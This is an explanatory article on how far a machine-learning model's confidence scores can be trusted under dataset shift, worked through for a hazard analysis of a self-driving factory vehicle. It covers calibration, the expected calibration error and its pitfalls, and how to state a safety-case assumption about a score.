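# What a hazard analysis may assume about a model's confidence score when the data shift

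## Confidence scores, calibration, dataset shift and hazard analysis

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning model attaches to an output as its estimated probability of being correct. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and diagnostic software all produce such scores, and the systems that use them often go ahead when the score is high and slow down, stop or ask a person when it is low. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently tell whether an obstruction lies ahead. An engineer who has to show that such a system is safe needs to know how far the score can be trusted, and whether it can still be trusted when the lighting, the floor or the traffic differ from those in the test. This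 work combines the statistics of prediction with hazard analysis, the older engineering practice of working out in advance how a plant or a machine could hurt someone.

### A factory vehicle that stops when in doubt

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) works through the case of a small self-driving flatbed in a manufacturing cell. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, funded the work, which does not necessarily reflect its policy. The vehicle carries raw materials to processing machines and finished parts to the next station. An AI system makes all steering and speed decisions using cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, without guide wires or magnetic tracks. People, pallets and other vehicles move around the same shop floor.

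Suppose that this vehicle carries a camera model that classifies each frame as "path clear" or "path blocked" and gives a confidence score. The control software maintains the vehicle's speed if the model reports "path clear" with a score of at least 0.95, and otherwise stops the vehicle. (The vehicle comes from Chambers; the camera model, rule and figures are invented for illustration.) The designer who set the action threshold at 0.95 presumably reasoned that at most one in twenty reports with such scores would be wrong.

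### From logits to a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger support for that class, but logits can take any value, negative ones included, so nobody can read them as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

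The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the camera model produces a logit of 4.0 for "clear" and 1.0 for "blocked", the exponentials are 54.6 and 2.7, and the probability of "clear" is 54.6/57.3, or 0.953. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so the vehicle keeps its speed. If the logit for "clear" were 3.9, the probability would be 0.948 and the vehicle would stop. The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, and it reaches 0.95 when the logit for "clear" exceeds the logit for "blocked" by about 2.94. The largest softmax output is the usual confidence score, and engineers commonly take it to be the probability that the predicted class is right.

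The arithmetic alone does not justify that reading. A frame that shows only a glove over the lens also yields two logits, and so two numbers that add up to 1. Any justification comes from training, which typically minimises the negative log-likelihood, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But a network trains on a finite set of examples, and once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. The inflated scores then carry over to new images, on which the network makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network overfitted on the penalty, so its classifications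 improved but its probabilities became less accurate.

Their broader finding, that modern networks are poorly calibrated, describes the networks of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated. So knowing that a score comes from a neural network isn't enough to tell whether it is well calibrated.

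### What calibration means

A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every score s, a share s of the outputs with that score is correct. For example, we would expect 80 of 100 outputs scored 0.8 to be correct. The model is overconfident at that score if clearly fewer are correct, and underconfident if clearly more are.

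The definition applies to groups of outputs, not to any single frame. A useless model can also satisfy it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the path in the factory is clear in 97% of frames, a camera model that reports "path clear, 0.97" for every frame meets the definition exactly, and the vehicle never stops for an obstacle.

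The left side of the formula is a probability over some population of inputs and right answers, such as frames from this building, with these lamps and this much traffic. If the population changes, that probability can change even if the model doesn't. The statement "the model is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it holds.

### Reading a reliability diagram

No finite test can check the formula directly, because the score varies continuously and hardly any two outputs share the same value. The usual substitute is a reliability diagram, which groups test outputs into bins of similar score and plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average score. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. According to *Confident AI* (2022), a point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because the average score in that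 bin is higher than the share of correct outputs.

Suppose that staff at the factory check 10,000 frames for which the camera model reported "path clear":

| Score range | Number of outputs | Average score | Share correct | Position in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.61 | above the diagonal |
| 0.6–0.7 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.66 | close to it |
| 0.7–0.8 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.74 | close to it |
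| 0.8–0.9 | 1,200 | 0.86 | 0.81 | below |
| 0.9–1.0 | 7,500 | 0.98 | 0.94 | below |

The table starts at 0.5 because, with two classes, the larger probability is never below that. The scores correspond to about 150 wrong reports in the bottom row, but the staff found 450. The vehicle does most of its driving on outputs from that row. The row also mixes scores from 0.90 to 0.95, at which the vehicle stops, with scores at which it keeps going, so the table does not give the error rate above the threshold. Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, so it would normally leave out the table's second column. Expected calibration error, a common summary figure, averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of outputs it holds.

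"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compares a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's accuracy roughly matched its confidence at each confidence level. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence score was well above its accuracy, so better accuracy is not evidence of better calibration.

### Three ways for the data to shift

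Dataset shift is any difference between the data on which a model was trained and tested and the data it receives in use. The standard kinds of shift differ in which part of the relation between the input x and the right answer y stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. It also describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers added game-engine images to the training data. The detector worked very well on rendered test images but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

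A model can lose calibration even when no right answer has changed, because its accuracy at each score is an average over different kinds of input. Suppose that among the factory's test frames with a score of 0.97, nine in ten showed a dry floor and one in ten a wet, shiny one, and that the model was right on 99% of the dry frames and 79% of the wet ones. The average is 97%, so the model is calibrated at that score. In a rainy month, half of the frames with that score show a wet floor, and the model's accuracy across all frames with that score falls to 89%.

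Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, then applied to the general population, where the proportions are different. For the factory vehicle, suppose that obstacles stood in the path in 5% of test frames, and that "path clear" reports with a score of 0.97 were right 97% of the time, or at odds of about 32:1. A new production line then fills the aisles with more pallets of the same kind, so that obstacles stand in the path in 20% of frames. The prior odds of a clear path drop from 19:1 to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, the odds at every score shrink by the same factor, 4/19, so 32:1 becomes about 6.8:1, and "path clear" reports with a score of 0.97 are now right 87% of the time.

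The right answer for a given input can also change, which is called concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays: after 2020, radiologists might label as COVID-19 pneumonia certain hazy patterns that they would earlier have labelled bacterial pneumonia. In the factory, the site manager might decide that a marked pedestrian lane counts as blocked even when it is empty. The camera images would look the same, but some answers that used to be right would now be wrong. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. A monitor that examines only camera images would miss the manager's decision for the same reason.

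Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested chest X-ray models on data in which the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all differed from the training data. Shifts can also be gradual, as when a camera lens wears. Some inputs, like the glove over the lens, belong to none of the model's classes, and Ovadia and colleagues treat these separately from shifted inputs that do belong to one. They also found that adjusting a model's scores using held-out data gave good calibration on test data of the same kind but did not guarantee it on shifted data.

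### Hazards, safeguards, HAZOP and safety cases

Safety engineers define "hazard" in slightly different ways. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) defines it as a source of potential harm and uses "mishap" for the harm itself. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Thomas's definition is more convenient for a moving vehicle. The hazard is the vehicle travelling at full speed with a person in its path, and whether a collision follows depends partly on whether the person steps aside. A wrong "path clear" can cause that state, so it is a safety-related failure, whereas a wrong "path blocked" usually causes only a needless stop. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components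 in System Assurance*, make the same distinction for traffic lights: labelling a red light green is critical for safety, while the opposite mistake affects only performance.

AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a safeguard as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events after an initiating event or reduces the consequences. For the factory vehicle, Chambers lists several safeguards, including safety laser scanners that force a stop, an operator who can take over remotely, hard-wired emergency stop buttons and physical barriers. The rule that stops the vehicle when the confidence score is below 0.95 is also a safeguard, but it helps only if the score tends to be low when the report is wrong, and both come from the same logits. Chambers warns that protection layers in such systems may not be independent, since a safeguard trained on data similar to the main model's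 could fail along with it. The stopping rule is even more exposed to this problem because it relies on the main model's own output.

Many industries look for hazards in advance with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industry in New South Wales, describe a team of about five to eight people who go through a design section by section. The chair is independent of the operator, and the team includes engineers and the staff who will run the plant. They use guidewords such as "more" to imagine departures from the design intent, such as more flow in a pipe. For each credible deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough. The guidelines advise against getting stuck on solutions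 during the meeting, because its purpose is to find problems.

Engineers developed HAZOP for process plants, but Molloy (2022) adapts such methods, including their guidewords, to machine-learned perception. Chambers's illustrative worksheet for the factory vehicle has a row with the parameter "model confidence" and the guideword "overconfidence". In this deviation, the vehicle's confidence in its clearance from an obstacle is too high, and it attempts a risky manoeuvre. One listed cause is inadequate validation of the confidence scores.

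The results of this work go into a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) follows a British defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Safety cases spread after a series of disasters, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. In the form that Dong and colleagues use, a top claim ("the vehicle is acceptably safe") is supported by smaller claims, and ultimately by evidence. Any assumption in the argument that needs explicit justification becomes a claim itself.

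For the factory vehicle, one such assumption is that a "path clear" output with a score of 0.95 or above is wrong at most one time in twenty. The designer relied on this when choosing the threshold. Any evidence for it comes from test frames taken on certain days, on a particular floor, with a particular amount of traffic, and the vehicle will keep operating after all of these have changed. What may the analyst assume about the score then?

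## Stating what the system needs from the score

What the system needs from the score depends on how the system uses it. A HAZOP team can look for departures from a design intent only if someone has written that intent down. The analyst therefore first traces the score through the software and notes every place where it affects what the vehicle does or what people believe about the vehicle's safety. For each use, the analyst writes down the weakest property of the score that would make the use sound, because a weaker property is easier to test and less likely to fail.

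The trace should also establish which number the software calls "confidence". Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two typed decision models, which choose among options the caller supplies. Laya returns the largest probability as "answer confidence" and a different figure, based on how evenly the probabilities are spread, as "confidence". Jev rescales the largest probability so that an even split between the options counts as zero. With two options, this turns 0.95 into 0.90, so an engineer who applied a probability threshold of 0.95 to Jev's score would actually require a probability of 0.975.

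Four properties are enough to describe most uses:

- Correct ordering: right outputs tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.
- A bounded error rate above the threshold: at most a stated share of the outputs scored at or above the threshold is wrong.
- Calibration at every score, as defined earlier.
- Calibration within each operating situation: P(correct | score = s, situation = g) = s, for every score s and every situation g on the analyst's list, such as wet floors or night shifts.

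*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a general form of the last property, as a standard of fairness. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen family, and the groups may overlap.

Suppose that the factory vehicle also has an object detector, which draws a box around each pallet or person it finds, and that the trace turns up five uses of a score:

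| Use | In the factory vehicle | Weakest of the four properties that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an action threshold | The vehicle stops if "path clear" scores below 0.95 | Bounded error rate above the threshold |
| Ranking | The detector keeps the best of several overlapping boxes | Correct ordering |
| Fusion | The software combines camera and LiDAR scores | Calibration at every score; within each situation if conditions vary |
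| Display | A remote operator sees the score | Calibration within each situation, including how sure the operator already is |
| Risk calculation | The analyst estimates how often the vehicle drives towards an obstacle | Calibration within each situation |

### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

Suppose three versions of the camera model give identical answers and differ only in their scores. As in the earlier example, 90% of frames show a dry floor and 10% a wet one. Each version answers correctly on 99% of the dry frames and 79% of the wet ones, so its overall accuracy is 97%.

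| Version | Score on dry floor | Score on wet floor | Calibrated overall | With a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.97 | yes | never stops; 3% of accepted outputs wrong |
| B | 0.99 | 0.79 | yes | stops on wet floors; 1% wrong |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | no | always stops |

Version A, which always outputs 0.97, is the perfectly calibrated but uninformative model described earlier. Version C is badly underconfident, but it ranks the frames in the same order as version B. With a threshold of 0.58, it would stop the vehicle on exactly the same frames as version B does at 0.95.

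A common measure of ordering, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for version A, no better than a coin toss, and 0.81 for B and C. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, reflects both properties. Ovadia and colleagues give its decomposition:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

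When the outcome being predicted is whether each output is right, uncertainty depends only on the accuracy and is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 for all three versions. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies from one score to another, and is 0 for A and 0.0036 for B and C. Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy, and is 0 for A and B and 0.143 for C. Because A and B have the same reliability, an analyst who sees only a good calibration figure cannot tell them apart.

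### Thresholds and rankings

The stopping rule treats all outputs scored at or above 0.95 alike, so outputs scored 0.96 need not be right 96% of the time, as long as few enough of the accepted outputs are wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that such a cut-off needs no calibration, because an engineer can choose it on held-out data so that, for instance, at most 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

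Reading a confidence threshold as an error rate can understate the errors if the model is not calibrated. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied the usual rule "answer at 0.9 or above" to Laya's scores on 1,065 items. The rule accepted 34.0% of the items, and 16.0% of those were wrong, whereas a calibrated model would have had at most 10% wrong. After recalibration, the same rule accepted 29.0% of the items, with 5.8% of those wrong.

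A designer who derives the threshold from the relative severity of the two errors needs more than a bounded error rate. A threshold of 0.95 is right if driving on when the path is blocked is 19 times as bad as stopping for nothing, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. If a person is blocking the path, 19 is surely far too low. This derivation treats scores near 0.95 as probabilities, so the scores must be calibrated there. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) starts from a medical decision with the same ratio and examines where to set the threshold when the only assumption is an upper limit on the miscalibration.

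Some targets are impossible to meet with any score. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, recommends checking for such targets before choosing a score. If the camera model were right on only 80% of frames and the vehicle had to keep moving on 90% of them, at least one in nine accepted outputs would be wrong, however good the score.

Ranking requires only that the scores be in the right order. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes for one object, then sorts them by score, keeps the highest and deletes the others that overlap it. Halving every score would not change which boxes it keeps. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes how this process can go wrong. If a badly placed box has a higher score than a well-placed one, the detector deletes the good box and misses the object. The paper calls this a calibration fault, but correct ordering would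 be enough to prevent it.

### Fusion with a second sensor

Fusion software usually multiplies odds. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, use this rule to detect pedestrians with a camera and LiDAR. Written for the factory vehicle, it is:

odds that the path is clear = prior odds × LR(camera) × LR(LiDAR)

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the sensor giving that score when the path is clear, divided by the probability of it giving that score when the path is blocked. Suppose the path is clear in 95% of frames, so the prior odds are 19:1, and each sensor reports "clear" with a score of 0.99, or odds of 99:1. Each likelihood ratio is then 99/19, or about 5.2, and the fused odds are about 516:1. If the camera is right only 97% of the time at that score, the true odds are about 168:1, and the fused output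 is wrong about three times as often as the software computes. Fusion does not reduce the camera's error, so the scores have to be calibrated wherever the software uses them.

The rule also assumes that, once we know whether the path is clear, one sensor's score carries no information about the other's. Fog can break this assumption by degrading both sensors at once. Venkatachalam and colleagues observe that score distributions change significantly with sensing conditions, and derive a context-dependent correction to each sensor's likelihood ratio. In tests with simulated fog, their method improved average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by 14% relative to fusion that did not adapt. Calibration on average is therefore not enough for a vehicle that works in changing conditions.

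Papers on fusion also use "calibration" more loosely. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) calls calibration crucial because LiDAR detectors are often underconfident and their scores are not directly comparable with a camera's. But it adjusts the scores to improve detection, not to make them true probabilities. An analyst who finds "calibrated scores" in a supplier's fusion documents should ask whether the supplier means true probabilities or scores adjusted to improve detection.

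### A score on the operator's screen

A remote operator combines the score with what he or she can see. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this with 703 participants in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

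The AI was perfectly calibrated by design in three groups, but the experimenters varied which cards participants saw, which changed how well participants' own confidence fitted with the AI's. The fit is poor if red is sometimes less likely when both the person and the AI are more confident of it. Calibration alone did not make the score equally useful to everyone. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two groups with a better fit switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

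*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that multicalibration with respect to the person's own confidence is sufficient for a good fit. For the factory, this means outputs scored 0.97 should be right 97% of the time even among pictures the operator finds doubtful. This requirement is demanding, and testing it means recording operators' judgements as well as the model's outputs and scores.

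### Scores in a risk calculation

A risk calculation uses scores to predict how often the model will be wrong. In a dry month, versions A and B both correctly predict that 3% of outputs will be wrong. In the earlier example's rainy month, half of the frames show a wet floor. Version A still predicts 3%, but version B correctly predicts 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 11%. Scores that are calibrated within each situation still give the right prediction when the mix of situations changes, provided that accuracy within each situation stays the same.

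In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) build a safety case for automated driving on the same kind of sum. They estimate the rate of dangerous perception errors for each condition, such as rain or poor lighting, and weight it by how often that condition occurs.

Scores that look calibrated on pooled data may be poorly calibrated on the individual datasets in the pool. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used Jev to detect misbehaviour by AI systems on 31 benchmarks. The expected calibration error was 0.047 on the pooled data, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with the 0.074 that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated model. The scores still ranked cases well within benchmarks, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but they would give misleading estimates of how common misbehaviour was in a given benchmark.

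Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that calibration of the top answer's score supports one family of decisions, namely whether to give that answer or reply "I don't know" when all wrong answers are equally bad. In the factory, a wrong "path clear" is more dangerous than a wrong "path blocked", so the analyst needs calibration for "path clear" outputs separately. Otherwise, "path blocked" outputs that are correct more often than their scores predict could hide the dangerous errors.

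### Objects without a score

The camera model scores every frame, so when it overlooks a pallet, it gives a wrong "path clear" result with a score attached. When the object detector misses a pallet, it produces no box and so no score. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) compares scores with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. It does not use recall, the share of actual objects found, because recall also counts missed objects, which have no score.

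Suppose the detector reports 100 pallets, each with a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are real. It is perfectly calibrated. If the images contain 150 pallets, it has missed 60, but missing 600 would not have changed its calibration.

Some metrics do count missed objects. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) treats each missed object as having a score of zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes one such metric, in which each real object adds (1 − score)² and each false box adds score². In the example, the 100 reported boxes contribute 9 and the 60 missed pallets contribute 60, or 1 each.

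A stopping rule based on the detector's scores would not help with these pallets, because the detector returns no boxes and so there is no low score to trigger the rule. The analyst has to state a separate assumption about how often the detector misses objects, and at what distance. Salay and colleagues, for example, define one type of error as failing to detect an object within 20 metres of the vehicle.

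### The assumption as a form

The analyst can now write the assumption for the stopping rule in a fixed form: under the specified conditions, at most a specified share of the relevant outputs with scores in a given range is wrong.

| Field | Entry for the factory vehicle |
|---|---|
| Output | "Path clear" from the installed version of the camera model; wrong if anything stands in the marked path |
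| Score range | Largest softmax output of 0.95 or above |
| Conditions | This building, its present lamps, a clean lens, current traffic; dry and wet floors separately |
| Maximum error rate | 5% on each type of floor |
| Statistical confidence | 95%, from labelled frames that nobody used to train the model or choose the threshold |
| Expiry | Six months, or any earlier change to the model, camera, lamps, floor or traffic |

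In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) similarly state certainty as a lower bound on the probability of being correct, justifiable at a given level of confidence. They also tie it to a single dangerous failure, as the "output" field does here.

The field for statistical confidence is there because an observed error rate can be low by luck. In Brom's audit, thresholds chosen from the observed rate alone fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Even a proper statistical bound covers only data like the test data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) states that its own bound for image classifiers requires the labelled images and the future ones to come from the same population. Brom also found that a threshold set for Jev on English text, with a promised accuracy of 95%, achieved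 that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales. An entry such as "normal operation" under "conditions" would therefore be too vague to be much use.

The designer's original figure of 5% is very weak. In a simulation of vehicles driving in convoy, Groß and colleagues accepted an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 about a dangerous error if a driver was supervising, and 1 in a million otherwise. Worse, if obstacles block the path in 5% of frames on each type of floor, a model that reports "path clear, 0.95" for every frame meets the limit and never stops the vehicle. The analyst needs a second requirement of the same form that limits the share of blocked frames the model may report as clear with a score of 0.95 or above.

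## Measuring calibration on test data, and where expected calibration error misleads

To fill in the form's "maximum error rate", the analyst needs evidence from labelled test data. A supplier who is asked for such evidence may well send an expected calibration error (ECE), which *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) calls the most common calibration metric. Its calculation takes four steps:

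1. Run the model on labelled data that nobody used to train or recalibrate it. Record each output's score and whether the output was right.
2. Divide the range of scores into bins, usually 10 to 20 of equal width.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct outputs, and drop the sign.
4. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all outputs, and add up the results.

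Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write this as

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share correct and conf(b) is the average score. For the factory's 10,000 "path clear" frames, the calculation is:

| Score range | Share of outputs | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution |
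|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.0018 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.0060 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.0300 |

The ECE is 0.0388, and more than three quarters of it comes from the last row. Nixon and colleagues find this typical, because trained networks give mostly high scores and so one or two bins largely determine the result. Step 3 drops the sign of each gap, so the ECE would be the same if every gap were reversed, even though the vehicle would then be stopping needlessly instead of driving towards obstacles. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a reliability diagram shows the direction of the gaps.

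### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose half of the outputs in the top bin have a score of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. The average score and the share correct are both 0.95, so the bin's gap is zero even though every score in it is off by 0.08. With its threshold of 0.95, the vehicle would stop on the more reliable half and keep going on the other, where 9% of the outputs are wrong rather than the 1% the scores imply.

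Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, for any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one scoring function, there is a population on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. That population is contrived, but they also found that binning underestimated the error of a real network, though less severely. They recalibrated an image classifier on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and measured its calibration error as the root of the average squared gap. With 15 bins they measured an error of about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice that.

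### Rare errors at the highest scores

ECE is an average over all outputs, so a large error on a few of them hardly changes it. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have a score of 0.999 and half of these are wrong, while the other 99% are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is then only 0.01 × 0.499, or about 0.005, the same as for a model that is overconfident by half a percentage point on every output. If the factory's camera model had the first kind of error and classified ten frames a second, it would produce 180 wrong reports an hour with a score of 0.999.

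Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, would expose these outputs if no other outputs shared their bin, but a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would mix them with many others. Narrower bins help, but then the largest gap may come from a bin with only three outputs, two of which happened to be errors.

### Small test sets

If a perfectly calibrated model's scores all lie near 0.9 and each bin holds ten outputs, only 39% of bins will contain exactly nine correct outputs. Eight or ten correct outputs produce a gap of 0.1, and the average gap over all bins is 0.07. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel, and adding more bins of ten doesn't bring the average down. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.07 when the true error is zero. Even with 1,000 outputs in each bin, the average gap is about 0.008.

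Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated this with realistic scores in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They drew 200 outputs from a perfectly calibrated model, repeated this a million times, and found that the calibration error estimated with the usual 15 bins was systematically large. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 outputs to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%.

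Statements about the direction of the bias can therefore seem to conflict. *V-ECE* (2026) describes binned ECE as biased upwards, whereas Kumar and colleagues prove that binning understates the error. Their proof assumes unlimited data, where cancellation is the only remaining distortion. In small samples, random scatter also raises the estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found errors in both directions, depending on the sample size and the number of bins, so an ECE of 0.03 reported without these could be too high or too low.

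### Bins, jumps and the remaining classes

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a small change in a model's scores causes a large change in ECE. In a factory version of the example, the path is clear in half of all frames, and the analyst checks the model's probability of "clear" (not the score of the top class). If that probability is 0.5 for every frame, the ECE is 0. Changing each score by 0.001, to 0.499 for blocked frames and 0.501 for clear ones, raises the ECE to 0.499, because the frames scored 0.499 are never clear and those scored 0.501 always are.

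The ECE depends on the number of bins, which is an arbitrary choice. With 15 equal bins, both probabilities fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0. With 10 or 20, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is about 0.5. Real models rarely behave like this, but Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

ECE also covers only the top class. Checking the full set of probabilities would require bins in as many dimensions as there are free probabilities, which the lecture notes call impractical beyond a few. With two classes this loses little, since the second probability is 1 minus the first. But suppose the factory replaced "path blocked" with "pallet" and "person". For an output of 0.6 for "pallet" and 0.4 for "person", the ECE would include only the 0.6. If the software slowed the vehicle whenever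 "person" exceeded 0.1, it would be relying on unchecked probabilities.

Pooling the classes can also hide errors. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-100 but with ten classes, and measured an ECE of 0.007. When they computed the error for each class separately and averaged the results, they got 0.021.

### What the alternatives repair

Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of outputs. In the factory, seven or eight of ten such bins would cover the scores above 0.9, where equal-width bins provide one. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins consistently less biased. They also propose ECE-sweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. In tests on ten image classifiers, choosing a recalibration method by ECE-sweep gave the same choice as a more careful estimate in seven cases, while choosing by standard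 ECE did so in three. But ECE-sweep relies on accuracy never falling as scores rise. Accuracy does fall in the cancellation example, so ECE-sweep would stop at a single bin and report zero.

Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues study one for the squared error, which replaces the squared gap in each bin with

[acc(b) − conf(b)]² − acc(b) × [1 − acc(b)] / (n_b − 1)

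For the calibrated model with ten outputs near 0.9 in each bin, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.009, so the corrected estimate averages zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of samples this estimate needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected estimate needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. The correction removes small-sample bias but does not prevent cancellation.

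The Brier score needs no bins until an analyst splits it into the three terms introduced earlier. If *a* is the overall share correct, then

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × [acc(b) − a]²

reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × [acc(b) − conf(b)]²

For the factory frames, these are 0.0969, 0.0085 and 0.0016, which gives a Brier score of about 0.090 if one ignores differences within bins. Perfect recalibration would lower it only to 0.088, although the top bin contains three times as many errors as its scores imply, so the Brier score is a poor way to detect miscalibration. However, it also improves when the confidence scores are more informative. By contrast, *Calibration in One Go* (2026) notes that always returning the average confidence can beat established recalibration methods on standard calibration metrics. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning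 Models* (2024) likewise plots calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the scores are. To make the split into three terms reproducible, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) fits a curve that never decreases and uses the fit to set the bins.

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, avoid bins by adapting the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. They sort the outputs by score and keep two running totals, one of correct outputs and one of scores, each divided by N. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov error is the largest difference between the totals. It equals the ECE if the model is overconfident at every score or underconfident at every score. For the factory frames it is about 0.034, slightly less than the ECE, because underconfidence at low scores offsets some of the overconfidence at high ones.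 Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, recommends plotting the running difference between the totals. The slope of the line over any range of scores shows the miscalibration in that range, with no bin width to choose.

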